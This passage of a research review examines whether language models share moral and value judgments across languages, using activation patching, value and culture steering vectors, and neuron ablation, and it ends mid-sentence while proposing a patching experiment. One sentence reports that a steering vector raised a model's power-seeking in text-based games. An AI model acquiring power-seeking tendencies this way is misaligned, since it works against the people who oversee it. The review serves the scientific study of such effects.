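Suppose an experimenter copies a hidden state from an English prompt about mocking a child into a Chinese prompt about comforting one, and the Chinese answer changes to "wrong". The English state may have supplied a moral judgment of cruelty, or only general disapproval. If it supplied only disapproval, a state from the prompt about hacking the hedges might have worked nearly as well. The general evaluation heads make this second possibility hard to dismiss. A convincing test would also need to copy states from prompts that call for disapproval on non-moral grounds.

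Disabling the English heads would raise the same difficulty. If doing so weakened verdicts as much in Chinese as in English, that would rule out fully separate computations. But the model could still apply different moral standards in the two languages at an earlier stage, and the same heads could then produce disapproval of the parents in the English paternity case and approval in the Chinese one.

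How much this matters depends partly on what a moral judgment is. Liga and colleagues note that some psychologists treat morality as a separate domain, while others treat it as one use of a general capacity for evaluation. If the second view is right, a model that uses the same components to produce approval in different languages would share a large part of moral judgment across them. It might still approve of different things in each language, and someone who corrects a model in English needs to know whether it does. Changing these heads to correct moral verdicts would probably also change the model's judgments about manners and safety.

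The evidence for general evaluation heads comes entirely from short English phrases and one-sentence scenarios. In many of them, a single word such as "mocking" is enough to determine the verdict. For a longer story such as the paternity case, the model may process the details in components that it hardly uses for a phrase about a crying child. Those components could be more specific to morality, or to a language, than the heads that convert their output into "acceptable" or "wrong".

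## Moving value directions from one language to another

An experimenter can compute a direction from text in one language and add it to the model's hidden states while it processes another. For example, the direction might be the average difference between the hidden states for honest and dishonest choices in English. If adding it to Chinese runs also makes the model choose the honest option more often, the later layers respond to it in both languages.

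Moving a value direction is a less demanding test than copying a verdict. A state copied from the English paternity story carries that story's details, while an average over thousands of stories keeps mainly what they have in common. A successful transfer therefore shows that a push towards honesty works in both languages, but not that the model gives honesty the same weight in both without the push.

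### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

The main evidence on values comes from *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, including patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law. A language model wrote dilemmas on topics from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it to a rival such as nepotism or personal gain. The dataset contains the 14,400 Chinese dilemmas that two reviewers approved, plus translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for a total of 86,400.

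In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. Allowing the resorts counts as upholding freedom, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path.

For each value and each layer, Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the options that uphold the value (μ⁺) and for the options that sacrifice it (μ⁻). They scaled the difference to length one:

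v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

They then steered only in the half of the layers where the two averages lie furthest apart, by adding the vector to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv, with α = 1, if the cosine similarity of h and v is above 0.1

The condition is meant to keep the vector from affecting unrelated text. It also means that the method adds the vector only where the hidden state already points slightly towards the value. The method therefore strengthens an existing leaning and is seldom applied where it could reverse an opposite one.

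Xu and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. The support rate is the probability that the model picks the option that upholds the value rather than the alternative. For the Likert score, the model sees only that first option and rates from 0 to 4 how much the option resembles its own choice. They report these ratings on a scale that appears to run to 100. The table gives the average score without steering and, in brackets, the gain from steering.

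| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Steering raises scores by 5.87 points on average, but more than half of the total gain comes from the three of the 16 settings that had the lowest scores before steering. The other 13 gain about 3.5 points on average. Most scores start near 90, so the vectors have little room to raise them.

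Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.26 points on average. It started no higher than Qwen3-8B, so lack of room to rise doesn't explain the small gain. One possible reason is that every model received a vector of the same length. If the larger model's hidden states are longer, a vector of that length changes them proportionally less.

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues took the vectors computed from the Chinese dilemmas and added them while the models answered in five other languages. They prepared French and Vietnamese versions of the test dilemmas for this experiment. The Likert score rose in all five languages, though they show the gains only in a chart. They conclude that the models' representations of these values are partly shared across languages.

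### What else the vectors might carry

That conclusion depends on the vectors working because of the values they represent. Xu and colleagues compared steering in different sets of layers in Qwen3-8B. Steering in the layers they selected raised the Likert score by 1.62 points, compared with 0.48 for the same number of random layers, while steering in all layers lowered it by 4.99. These results support their choice of layers, but they report no test of a random vector, or of one value's vector on dilemmas about another value.

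Without such a test, a general tendency to give high ratings could explain part of the gain, because the model rates only the options that uphold a value. If steering raised its ratings for nepotism and concealment just as much, the Likert score would be the same. The support rate avoids this problem because the model chooses between two options. But the option that upholds the value is always labeled A, so a vector that also carried a preference for A would raise the support rate.

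The vectors could also encode approval of decent conduct in general. An option that sacrifices integrity for personal image is worse by most standards, so the general evaluation heads that respond to both cruelty and bad manners would presumably respond to it too. If the vectors do encode general approval, the integrity vector should work nearly as well on dilemmas about friendliness. Vectors for four of the values also raised a general harmlessness score on questions from a separate Chinese safety test, which fits this reading.

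The support rates for individual values suggest that the vectors have different effects. In Qwen3-8B, steering for the rule of law raised the rate by 8.5 points in English and 29.2 in Japanese, from about 64% in both languages. Steering for freedom raised it by no more than 5.6 points in any of the four languages. This is surprising because freedom was one of the easiest values to read from hidden states and the rule of law one of the hardest. A direction can distinguish two kinds of choice well without having much influence on which one the model makes.

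Some of the published figures need checking. For example, a competing method that uses sparse features reportedly raised Llama's Russian score of 81.69 by 24.69 points, which would put it above 100.

### English vectors on a questionnaire about values

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) make some of the missing comparisons. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and tradition. They asked models thousands of questions that real users had asked chatbots, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. To get a vector for each value, they took the average hidden state over answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over answers that didn't.

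They did this twice in English. For *intrinsic* vectors, which are meant to capture how the model expresses a value by itself, the model answered without special instructions. For *prompted* vectors, which are meant to capture how it expresses a value on request, they first instructed the model to prioritise the value.

Han and colleagues then added the English vectors while models answered Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how much it resembles that person on a six-point scale. The table shows the average change for Qwen2.5-7B over the ten values. The last two rows use each vector with its projection onto the other removed.

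| English vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

The vectors worked better in Spanish and French than in English, and somewhat less well in Chinese and Korean. The changes were large for a six-point scale, although the researchers had chosen each vector's layer based on its results on this same questionnaire. The vectors also changed how the model responded to dilemmas in all five languages, and were only moderately less effective outside English.

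When the part that intrinsic and prompted vectors share is removed, intrinsic vectors lose most of their effect, while prompted vectors keep about three quarters of theirs. The difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors is similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues link it to following instructions. Adding the average of these differences made models comply better with instructions about grammatical gender in a translation task. When a prompted vector raises a score in Korean, part of the increase may therefore come from a general tendency to follow the prompt, so intrinsic vectors are better evidence about values.

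A tendency to agree could still inflate the intrinsic results, since agreeing with every item raises the score for every value. But the vectors probably do more than make the model agree. In a set of text-based games, adding the intrinsic vector for power increased Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking by 6.6%, while adding the one for benevolence reduced it by 3.2%. These opposite effects are hard to explain by a general tendency to agree, but they come from English runs. Repeating the comparison in other languages would show whether the difference between the two values also transfers.

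In another experiment, Han and colleagues identified individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that contribute to the part common to the intrinsic and prompted vectors in English, then multiplied their activity while the model answered the questionnaire. Scores rose by 1.28 points in English, 0.91 in Chinese and 1.50 in Korean. This is stronger evidence that the languages share parts of the model than the effect of an added vector. Adding a vector can introduce activity that was absent in Korean, whereas multiplication only affects neurons that are already active, so at least some of these neurons must be active in Korean. Amplifying neurons specific to the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.39 points on average, though there were also fewer of them.

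Transfer depended on the model and on the strength of the push. In Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate push with intrinsic vectors raised scores in all five languages. Doubling the strength lowered scores in Chinese and Korean, while English scores still rose. When Llama answered in its own words, the stronger push raised scores in every language, so the drop in Chinese and Korean probably came from trouble with the fixed answer scale.

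In Qwen2.5-1.5B, English vectors mostly failed to raise questionnaire scores in other languages. In Korean, all four kinds of vector lowered scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 points, which looks more like disruption of the model than a change in its values. Lim and colleagues found a different pattern with knowledge questions, where steering towards English worked best in a small model. A very small model may handle a Korean questionnaire too poorly for any direction shared across languages to have a visible effect.

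### Syllogisms

Directions for things other than values also transfer between languages, so we can learn little about morality in particular from transfer alone. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) studied syllogisms, in which a conclusion can be true without following from the premises. For example, "All celestial bodies are stars" and "Some planets are celestial bodies" don't imply that no planets are stars. Models often accept such arguments because the conclusion sounds right.

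Maraia and colleagues trained a probe on a model's hidden states to tell valid from invalid syllogisms. When the model read a new syllogism, the probe classified it, and the researchers moved the hidden state towards the average for that class. They used only English examples to build the probe and the averages, then tested both in nine other languages, including Russian, Chinese and Swahili. Average accuracy in those languages rose from 65% to 83% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 58% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B.

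The method relies on the probe for the answer. When the probe was right, each of the four steered models was right at least 97% of the time on average. For Qwen, the English probe was right on 87% of syllogisms in other languages, compared with 65% for Qwen itself. Qwen's hidden states therefore contained information about validity in a form common to many languages, but the model often failed to use it. Similarly, a value direction might be present in Chinese and affect the model's answers when added, yet contribute little to its ordinary Chinese answers.

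More complex forms of steering transferred less well. Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to turn the model's state for a concrete syllogism into its state for the abstract form, such as "all X are Y". In Mistral-7B, one of these networks led to the right answer in 92% of English cases where the probe was right, but in only 48% of such cases in other languages. The success rate fell much less with a linear version. Evidently, a model's representations can share a broad contrast between valid and invalid across languages but differ in the finer structure behind it.

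### Metaphors and idioms

Figurative language is a harder case, because an idiom in one language often has no counterpart in another. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm by subtracting the average state for literal image captions from the average for figurative examples. They added these directions while four models continued plain captions in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian or German. Across 408 comparisons that used a direction from a different language, the share of texts with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%.

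When the direction came from the same language, the researchers also tested random vectors of equal strength. The random vectors left the share close to its usual level, and the real directions did better on average for every combination of model and language. Xu and colleagues' value vectors still need to be compared with random vectors in this way.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the part of each language's direction that other languages share. They averaged the directions from all the other languages, removed the component along this average from the language's own direction, and rescaled the remainder to full length before adding it. For all 24 pairs of model and language, the remainder worked less well on average than the language's own direction, but the loss varied greatly, for example between two languages in Qwen3-8B.

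| Direction added | English texts with the intended figure | Chinese texts with the intended figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| The language's own | 21.9% | 28.0% |
| Average of the other languages | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| The language's own, without the common part | 8.6% | 24.2% |

Removing the common part eliminates the effect in English but leaves most of it in Chinese, so in Chinese the model can use a language-specific direction as well as the common one. The same experiment on values would show whether steering for integrity in Chinese relies on what Chinese shares with English. The experiments on single nouns did not remove the common part, so their averages could not rule out a partly language-specific code.

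The common part is not specific to one figure of speech. When Liu and colleagues averaged the directions for the other figures, such as irony and idiom to produce metaphor, the average also increased use of the intended figure. So some of what transfers may be a livelier style, or one less like that of image captions. Similarly, some of what transfers with a value direction could be general approval rather than the specific value.

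Directions from a language can also work well in other languages even when steering in that language fails. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the share of figurative texts in other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, but directions from other languages slightly lowered the share in Bengali. When asked directly for the figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it in only 20.8% of Bengali texts. Ministral-3-8B did so in 61.1%, and it also responded better to steering. Qwen3-8B's limited skill in Bengali probably hides part of the effect, so if a value direction fails in one language, experimenters should first check whether the model can express that value in that language at all.

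### A common lever and different verdicts

A simplified model shows why a direction can transfer while verdicts still differ. Let h_L be the hidden state that a case produces in language L. Suppose the later layers turn it into a preference by weighting its entries with w, then add a bias b_L that depends on the language:

preference in L = w · h_L + b_L

Adding αv to the hidden state changes the preference by α(w · v), which is the same in every language. The experiment therefore tests whether languages share the weights w. The states h_L and the biases b_L can differ by any amount. In the paternity case, suppose the score for "wrong" minus the score for "acceptable" is +1 in English and −3 in Chinese. A vector that adds 2 to both gives +3 and −1, so the model still prefers "wrong" in English and "acceptable" in Chinese.

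A difference in h_L corresponds to language-dependent readings, and a difference in b_L to altered expression. A vector could also transfer between languages even if the model judges separately in each, provided the vector is added after the language-specific computations. A failure to transfer would be more informative. If an honesty vector derived from Chinese worked well in Chinese, and one derived from English worked only in English, the two languages would probably rely on different directions.

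*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that a model for English and Indic languages detects harm along nearly the same direction in the languages compared. The model's response follows a second direction, almost at right angles to the first. If moral verdicts work similarly, the model could recognize an act as harmful in two languages, but that recognition could affect its answer more in one than in the other.

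Steering raised Mistral-7B's scores in every language Xu and colleagues tested, but its answers without steering differed widely between languages. Without steering, it averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian, and it rated the county governor's decision 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. The wording of the scale may contribute, since the Japanese labels for 2 and 3 both include the phrase "somewhat similar". But wording alone can't explain Mistral's gap, because Qwen3-8B's averages on the same scales differed by less than five points.

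Steering reduced the gap between Mistral's Chinese and Russian scores from about 28 points to 10. The smaller gap isn't good evidence that the model uses the same judgment in both languages, because the Russian score was already close to the top of the scale and could hardly rise. The prompt also instructed the models to rate only whether they would do the same, and not to judge whether the behaviour was right, so the ratings aren't quite moral verdicts.

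The vectors could still help locate where in the model the disagreement about the governor arises. An experimenter would measure how far the Chinese and Russian hidden states for this dilemma lie along the freedom direction. If the Chinese state lies much lower in the middle layers, Mistral represents the decision differently before it answers. If the two states lie equally far along, the difference must come from later layers or from another consideration. Mistral's Chinese explanation stressed the protection of nature, and harmony with nature is another of the 12 values, so a low score for freedom may partly reflect a high score for harmony.

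## Separating the effect of language from the effect of culture

The value vectors that Xu and colleagues computed from Chinese dilemmas may reflect the Chinese language as well as the society the dilemmas describe. Any Chinese prompt has the same ambiguity, because it suggests that the person asking lives in China, and perhaps that the people in the story do too. A model might favor the parents in the paternity case because it processes Chinese text differently from English text, or because it infers that the family is Chinese and applies standards it associates with Chinese families.

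The *language signal* is whatever in the hidden states marks a text as Chinese, and the *culture signal* is whatever marks the situation as belonging to China. They normally occur together, so an experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed.

### Stating the country

The simplest way to change the culture signal alone is to state the country in the prompt. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

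They then tested seven models on about 12,000 questions, such as which of two names is more likely to be the user's, or which drink is most common "around here". One option was American and the other came from Bangladesh, France, Russia or Turkey. They asked each question in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey."

The models chose the local answer much more often when prompted in English with the country stated than when prompted in the local language without it. The gap averaged 35 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. But this comparison changes both the language and whether the country is stated, so some of the gap may come from the models' trouble with the local language. That seems especially likely for the largest gap, which was 68 points for the small model Aya-8B in Bengali.

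A single local word can have much of the effect of stating the country. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a word like "baklava" or "lira" at the start of the prompt, the gap shrank considerably. Such a word also appears in the moral stories that Li and colleagues translated into Chinese, where Xiaohongshu replaced YouTube. That word would have signaled the culture even if the rest of the story had stayed in English.

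### A vector for living in Turkey

To get a vector for each culture, Veselovsky and colleagues took the last token's hidden state in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B for prompts with and without the country, in the same language:

v(Turkey) = average state with "I live in Turkey" − average state without it

Because both averages come from prompts in the same language, subtracting one from the other largely cancels the language signal. The researchers added the vector to prompts that did not state the country. They also tested a "universal" vector for each country, the average of the other countries' vectors. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer; guessing would give 50%.

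| Country | Nothing added | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

A country's own vector recovers between 25% (France) and 63% (Russia) of the gain from stating the country. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the layer and strength that worked best for each country. The vectors recovered about 65% of the gain on questions about cities, but only 16% on CulturalBench, an existing collection of questions about customs and everyday life. Customs are closer to morality than city names are, so a culture vector may affect moral verdicts less than the overall figures suggest.

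The vectors carry over to other tasks. A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%, and it did as well on CulturalBench as the vector computed from all the tasks. Vectors computed from English prompts also raised the share of local answers in other languages, and subtracting them made the answers more American.

Single examples from two vectors suggest that a vector can point to a broad region more than to a country. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance and added the Turkish vector, the model described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described a classical dance from southern India.

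The universal vector is more puzzling, because the one for Turkey is computed without any Turkish examples. It may strengthen a general process by which the model treats the language of a prompt as a clue to the user's culture. But one option was always American, so the vector might just represent "not American". Consistent with this, the universal vector for the United States worked best in this test when the researchers subtracted it.

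Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture. The universal vector raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 57% for Russia, slightly more than Russia's own vector did, but only from 23% to 29% for France. For the United States, adding the vector now worked best, raising the share from 22% to 37%. So avoiding American answers can't be the whole explanation. Stating the country still worked far better, with 84% to 91% correct.

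### How much the language alone contributes

Veselovsky and colleagues also computed vectors for a change of language, by subtracting the model's state for an English question from its state for the translation. Neither version named a country. These vectors raised the rate of local answers by 5 to 10 points, compared with 6.5 to 26 points for the vectors from stated countries. These gains may still overstate the effect of language, because the researchers used only translations that the model had already answered in the local way, and those states probably contained some culture signal too.

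They also patched the last token's state from a translated question into its English original. They labelled the options A and B in the translation and 1 and 2 in the original, so a copied letter would be easy to recognise. Patches between about layers 23 and 30 often made the model choose the local answer in the English run, using the labels 1 and 2. Patches from prompts that stated the country worked in the same layers and had a stronger effect. The question's language and a stated country therefore seem to become usable signals at about the same depth.

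New labels are not enough, because the translation keeps the options in the same order. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a copied state can specify a position in the list. Here, a state that specified only "the second option" would produce the local answer without carrying any information about culture. Reversing the order of the options in the donor would distinguish a copied position from copied information about culture.

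*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge, reports that language vectors brought no reliable improvement. To make each vector, the researchers averaged a model's hidden states over 1,000 sentences in one language and subtracted the average for translations into other languages. They added the vectors to several models, including Qwen2.5-72B. The best configurations gained about 1.5 points for individual regions, but other configurations lost accuracy, and average gains stayed below half a point.

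This result against language vectors is weaker than it may seem because the questions already named a country, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?", so the language vector had little to add to the culture signal. The language vector also could not distinguish between countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Ecuador, which received the same Spanish vector. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors conflate language with culture.

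The effects of language vectors varied more than those of random vectors, which stayed near zero, but the random effects were averaged over four draws before the comparison. Averaging four independent effects halves their spread, so random vectors would have looked steadier even if each one disturbed the model as much as a language vector. It is therefore unclear whether the language vectors did anything that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not.

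### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

The vectors do not show which parts of a model respond to culture. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for individual neurons that are active for one culture but not specific to its language. They used six languages, including Danish and Persian, and treated each as the language of one culture.

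For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on Wikipedia text in each language, then converted these rates into shares p that add up to one. They calculated the entropy of the shares:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The entropy is low if a neuron is active almost entirely for one language and high if it is equally active for all. They classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific. They then did the same with a new collection of texts on each culture, including proverbs, poems, survey answers and judgments about norms, to find the culture-specific neurons. From these they removed the neurons specific to the culture's language:

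pure culture neurons = culture-specific neurons − language-specific neurons

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Disabling these remaining neurons in Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at predicting text about the corresponding culture. The effect was 76.3% as large as that of disabling all the culture neurons for that culture. Predictions of text about other cultures got only slightly worse, and disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

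The subtraction removes neurons that are specific to German encyclopedia articles, but other neurons are also specific to German. The culture texts include German survey statements (for example, that family is important in the speaker's life), slang, dialect and verse. A neuron that responds to informal German would be much more active for these texts than for Wikipedia, so it would count as a pure culture neuron. English texts about German customs and German texts about American customs would test whether the neurons respond to the culture or the language.

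Namazifard and Galke found no neurons specific to culture in general, but their method would almost certainly miss such neurons. A neuron that helps the model adapt to any culture would be active for all six cultures, so its entropy would be too high for selection. Their results therefore need not conflict with Veselovsky and colleagues' universal vector, and they do not show whether different languages use common components to apply cultural knowledge.

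### Steering towards English and towards local culture

Making a model's languages more alike can make its answers less specific to a country or culture. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) give the example of "What is the emergency number?", which has different correct answers in different countries. They tested four ways of bringing other languages closer to English in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Three involved further training, and the fourth added a vector to shift the model towards English.

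The researchers measured accuracy in six languages on academic questions, whose answers should be the same everywhere, and on questions about everyday life from which they had removed any mention of the country. All four methods improved accuracy on the academic questions but reduced it on the everyday ones, a loss the researchers call "cultural erasure". Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised academic accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered everyday accuracy by 3.4.

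To test whether the models had lost the local knowledge, they added a local-culture vector, computed as Veselovsky and colleagues computed theirs, from prompts with and without the country's name. This restored some of the local answers, though fewer in the most strongly aligned models. The models evidently still had much of the knowledge but had stopped using it when only the language indicated the culture.

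Of the model's 48 layers, the vector towards English improved academic answers most at layer 20, and the local-culture vector improved everyday answers most at layer 28. Adding both vectors, each at its best layer, improved both kinds of answer more than adding either alone. The changes were small. In one of the trained models, adding the English vector at a middle layer raised academic accuracy by 0.16 points and lowered everyday accuracy by 0.45 points.

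The two vectors overlapped considerably in the early layers but became nearly perpendicular in deeper ones. Han, Agrawal and Briakou conclude that in the deeper layers, language and local culture can be adjusted with little interference. The angle alone is weak support for this, because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers also computed the English vector from academic questions and the local one from everyday questions, so the difference in subject could have contributed to the angle.

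Agreement between a trained model's verdicts in different languages is therefore not good evidence that the model has one moral judgment. If training made the Chinese verdict on the paternity case match the English one, it might have done so by weakening the influence of the Chinese setting. The model could still have all the knowledge of Chinese family norms that led to its earlier verdict, and a single mention of Chengdu might bring that verdict back.

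### When two directions are independent

In *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two concepts count as causally separable if changing one leaves the other unaffected. The study compares eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 pairs, such as English and French, the researchers took translated words and averaged the differences between the vectors the model uses to score those words as output. They then measured how far two such directions, γ and γ′, overlap:

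overlap = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

Here Σ describes how the vectors of all words in the vocabulary vary together. Variation common to many words could make unrelated directions look alike, and dividing by Σ reduces this effect.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common hardly overlapped. Marinov and colleagues point out that this can happen by chance in a high-dimensional space, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. An intervention aimed at Spanish may therefore also affect Portuguese. Adding a direction made words in the intended language more likely, but gave little control over the text the model then wrote.

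Their measure could help separate language from culture, but they did not compare a language direction with a cultural one. Such a comparison might be difficult. In their results, directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, because German capitalises its nouns. If a spelling convention can become part of a language's direction, an association with the society that speaks the language could too. Removing the Chinese language direction from a model might then also remove some of the signal for Chinese culture.

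### Changing values without changing the language

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) is the study closest to moral questions. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two axes by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience, authority, national pride and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers security, happiness, trust, political petitions and homosexuality.

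Dang and colleagues had a language model write 600 English scenarios that force a choice between the ends of an axis. In one example, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. The score P is the probability of the secular or self-expressive option:

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

where z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two answer letters. The researchers assigned the letters at random, so a preference for A could not masquerade as a value.

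They then computed a vector for each axis from the difference between the two options, with no country mentioned, and applied it to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Adding the vector moved the choices towards secular or self-expressive values, and subtracting it moved them the other way. Increasing the strength beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 had little further effect. Some levelling off is inevitable because P cannot exceed 1. Measuring the difference between the logits would show whether the vector had lost its influence.

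The researchers could not move the models along one axis without moving them along the other. They measured this with an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| ÷ |movement on the intended axis|

E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. For example, pushing Llama one unit towards secular values would typically also move it about 0.7 units towards one end of the other axis. Telling the model which country it came from, and how people there typically answered the survey, lowered E to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for Gemma and Qwen.

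Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also related among humans, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. This may explain some of the entanglement, since a model trained on human text could learn which values often go together. But a correlation across countries doesn't measure the same thing as the effect of steering one model, so the figures can't be compared to tell whether the coupling is equally strong. Both vectors might also contain a general preference for the more permissive option.

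Entanglement makes it hard to tell why a culture vector changed a moral verdict. Suppose an experimenter uses a culture vector to reduce a model's respect for parental authority, and in Chinese the model stops siding with the parents. The vector may also have changed how much the model trusts people or values self-expression, and either change could have affected its view of the girlfriend.

Stating a country had much less effect on these choices than on Veselovsky and colleagues' factual questions. The researchers told each model, in English, that it was a person born and living in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. This brought the model significantly closer to that country's survey position in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, and it moved Llama slightly further from the Indian and Mexican positions. A profile listing typical survey answers brought models closer in some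 cases, though never significantly for Llama.

Using the profile and the value vectors together worked for almost every combination. But the researchers had used separate scenarios to choose, for each country, the vector strength that brought the model closest to that country's position. The vectors can therefore move a model towards Vietnamese survey answers, but the researchers had to set those answers as the target.

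### One evaluator that takes the culture into account

None of these six studies measured a moral verdict in more than one language. Three measured answers about names, customs and everyday life, one measured how well a model predicts text, and one measured the scores of words. Dang and colleagues came closest, because some of their scenarios depend on whether abortion or homosexuality is justifiable. In scenarios on these two topics, the choices of 65 Vietnamese participants matched their direct survey answers. But Dang and colleagues tested the models only in English, and their scenarios ask which option to choose, which is not quite the same as asking whether conduct is wrong.

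A model must use the culture signal to answer questions about local facts, because the most common name in Turkey, for example, differs from the most common name in the United States. Moral questions do not clearly require this. A model might know a lot about Chinese families and still judge the parents by the standard it would apply anywhere. The small effect of stating a country in Dang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this possibility, although larger models may respond differently.

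If a model does use the culture signal in moral cases, it can give different verdicts in different languages without making separate judgments. A simple version of the paternity case shows how. Suppose one evaluator weighs the intrusion on the girlfriend, i, against the parents' authority, a, and takes the importance of authority, k, from the culture signal:

score for "wrong" − score for "acceptable" = i − k·a

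Suppose i is 3 and a is 2 in both languages. If the English prompt suggests an American family and k is 1, the result is +1 and the model condemns the parents. If the Chinese prompt suggests a Chinese family and k is 3, the result is −3 and the model judges in their favor. The model applies the same rule to the same facts but infers a different society from each prompt. This is a form of language-dependent readings in which the evaluator's input includes a guess about where the story takes place.

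On this account, the verdict should follow the setting when the setting and the language conflict. An English story about a family in Chengdu should move the model's verdict towards the parents' side, and a Chinese story about a family in Ohio should move it away from that side. If the Chinese and English verdicts differed just as much when both versions gave the same setting, the culture signal would not explain the difference. The experimenter would first have to check that the model had registered the setting, for instance with questions about local facts. The prompt would also have to state where the narrator lives, since a model may otherwise infer that someone writing in Chinese about Ohio still has Chinese expectations.

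If stating the setting removed only part of the difference, the rest could come from the translation, from a late preference for one answer, or from separate judgments.

Culture vectors could provide stronger evidence against a single evaluator. Suppose vectors for life in China changed factual answers in both languages, but changed verdicts only in the language they were computed from. The model would then have a culture signal common to both languages but use it differently when judging in each.

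As with value vectors, success in both languages would be less decisive, because two separate evaluators could each have learned to give parental authority more weight in cases set in China. Stating the same setting in both languages would then make their verdicts more similar too.

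## How a direct test on moral verdicts would work, and what it could prove

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that copies a hidden state from one language into another and measures the effect on a moral verdict. In March, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) called it an open question whether even a steering vector computed from English text would work on a prompt in another language. Xu and colleagues have since shown that Chinese value vectors shift answers in other languages, but those answers were not verdicts on conduct.

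The direct test is therefore still hypothetical, and its worked examples use invented figures. An experimenter would need a model with open weights, moral stories in two languages, and a way to read the verdict from a single token. In the examples, the donor run is in English and the recipient run is in Chinese. A full test would also copy from Chinese to English.

### Measuring how far the verdict moves

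The experimenter starts with a minimal pair in both languages, such as the paternity story with demanding and with helpful parents. For each run, D is the log-odds of "wrong" over "acceptable" in the recipient's language:

D = log [P("wrong") / P("acceptable")]

A positive D means that the model prefers "wrong". The patch effect E compares the shift caused by the copied state with the shift caused by rewriting the story:

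E = (D patched − D recipient) / (D opposite version − D recipient)

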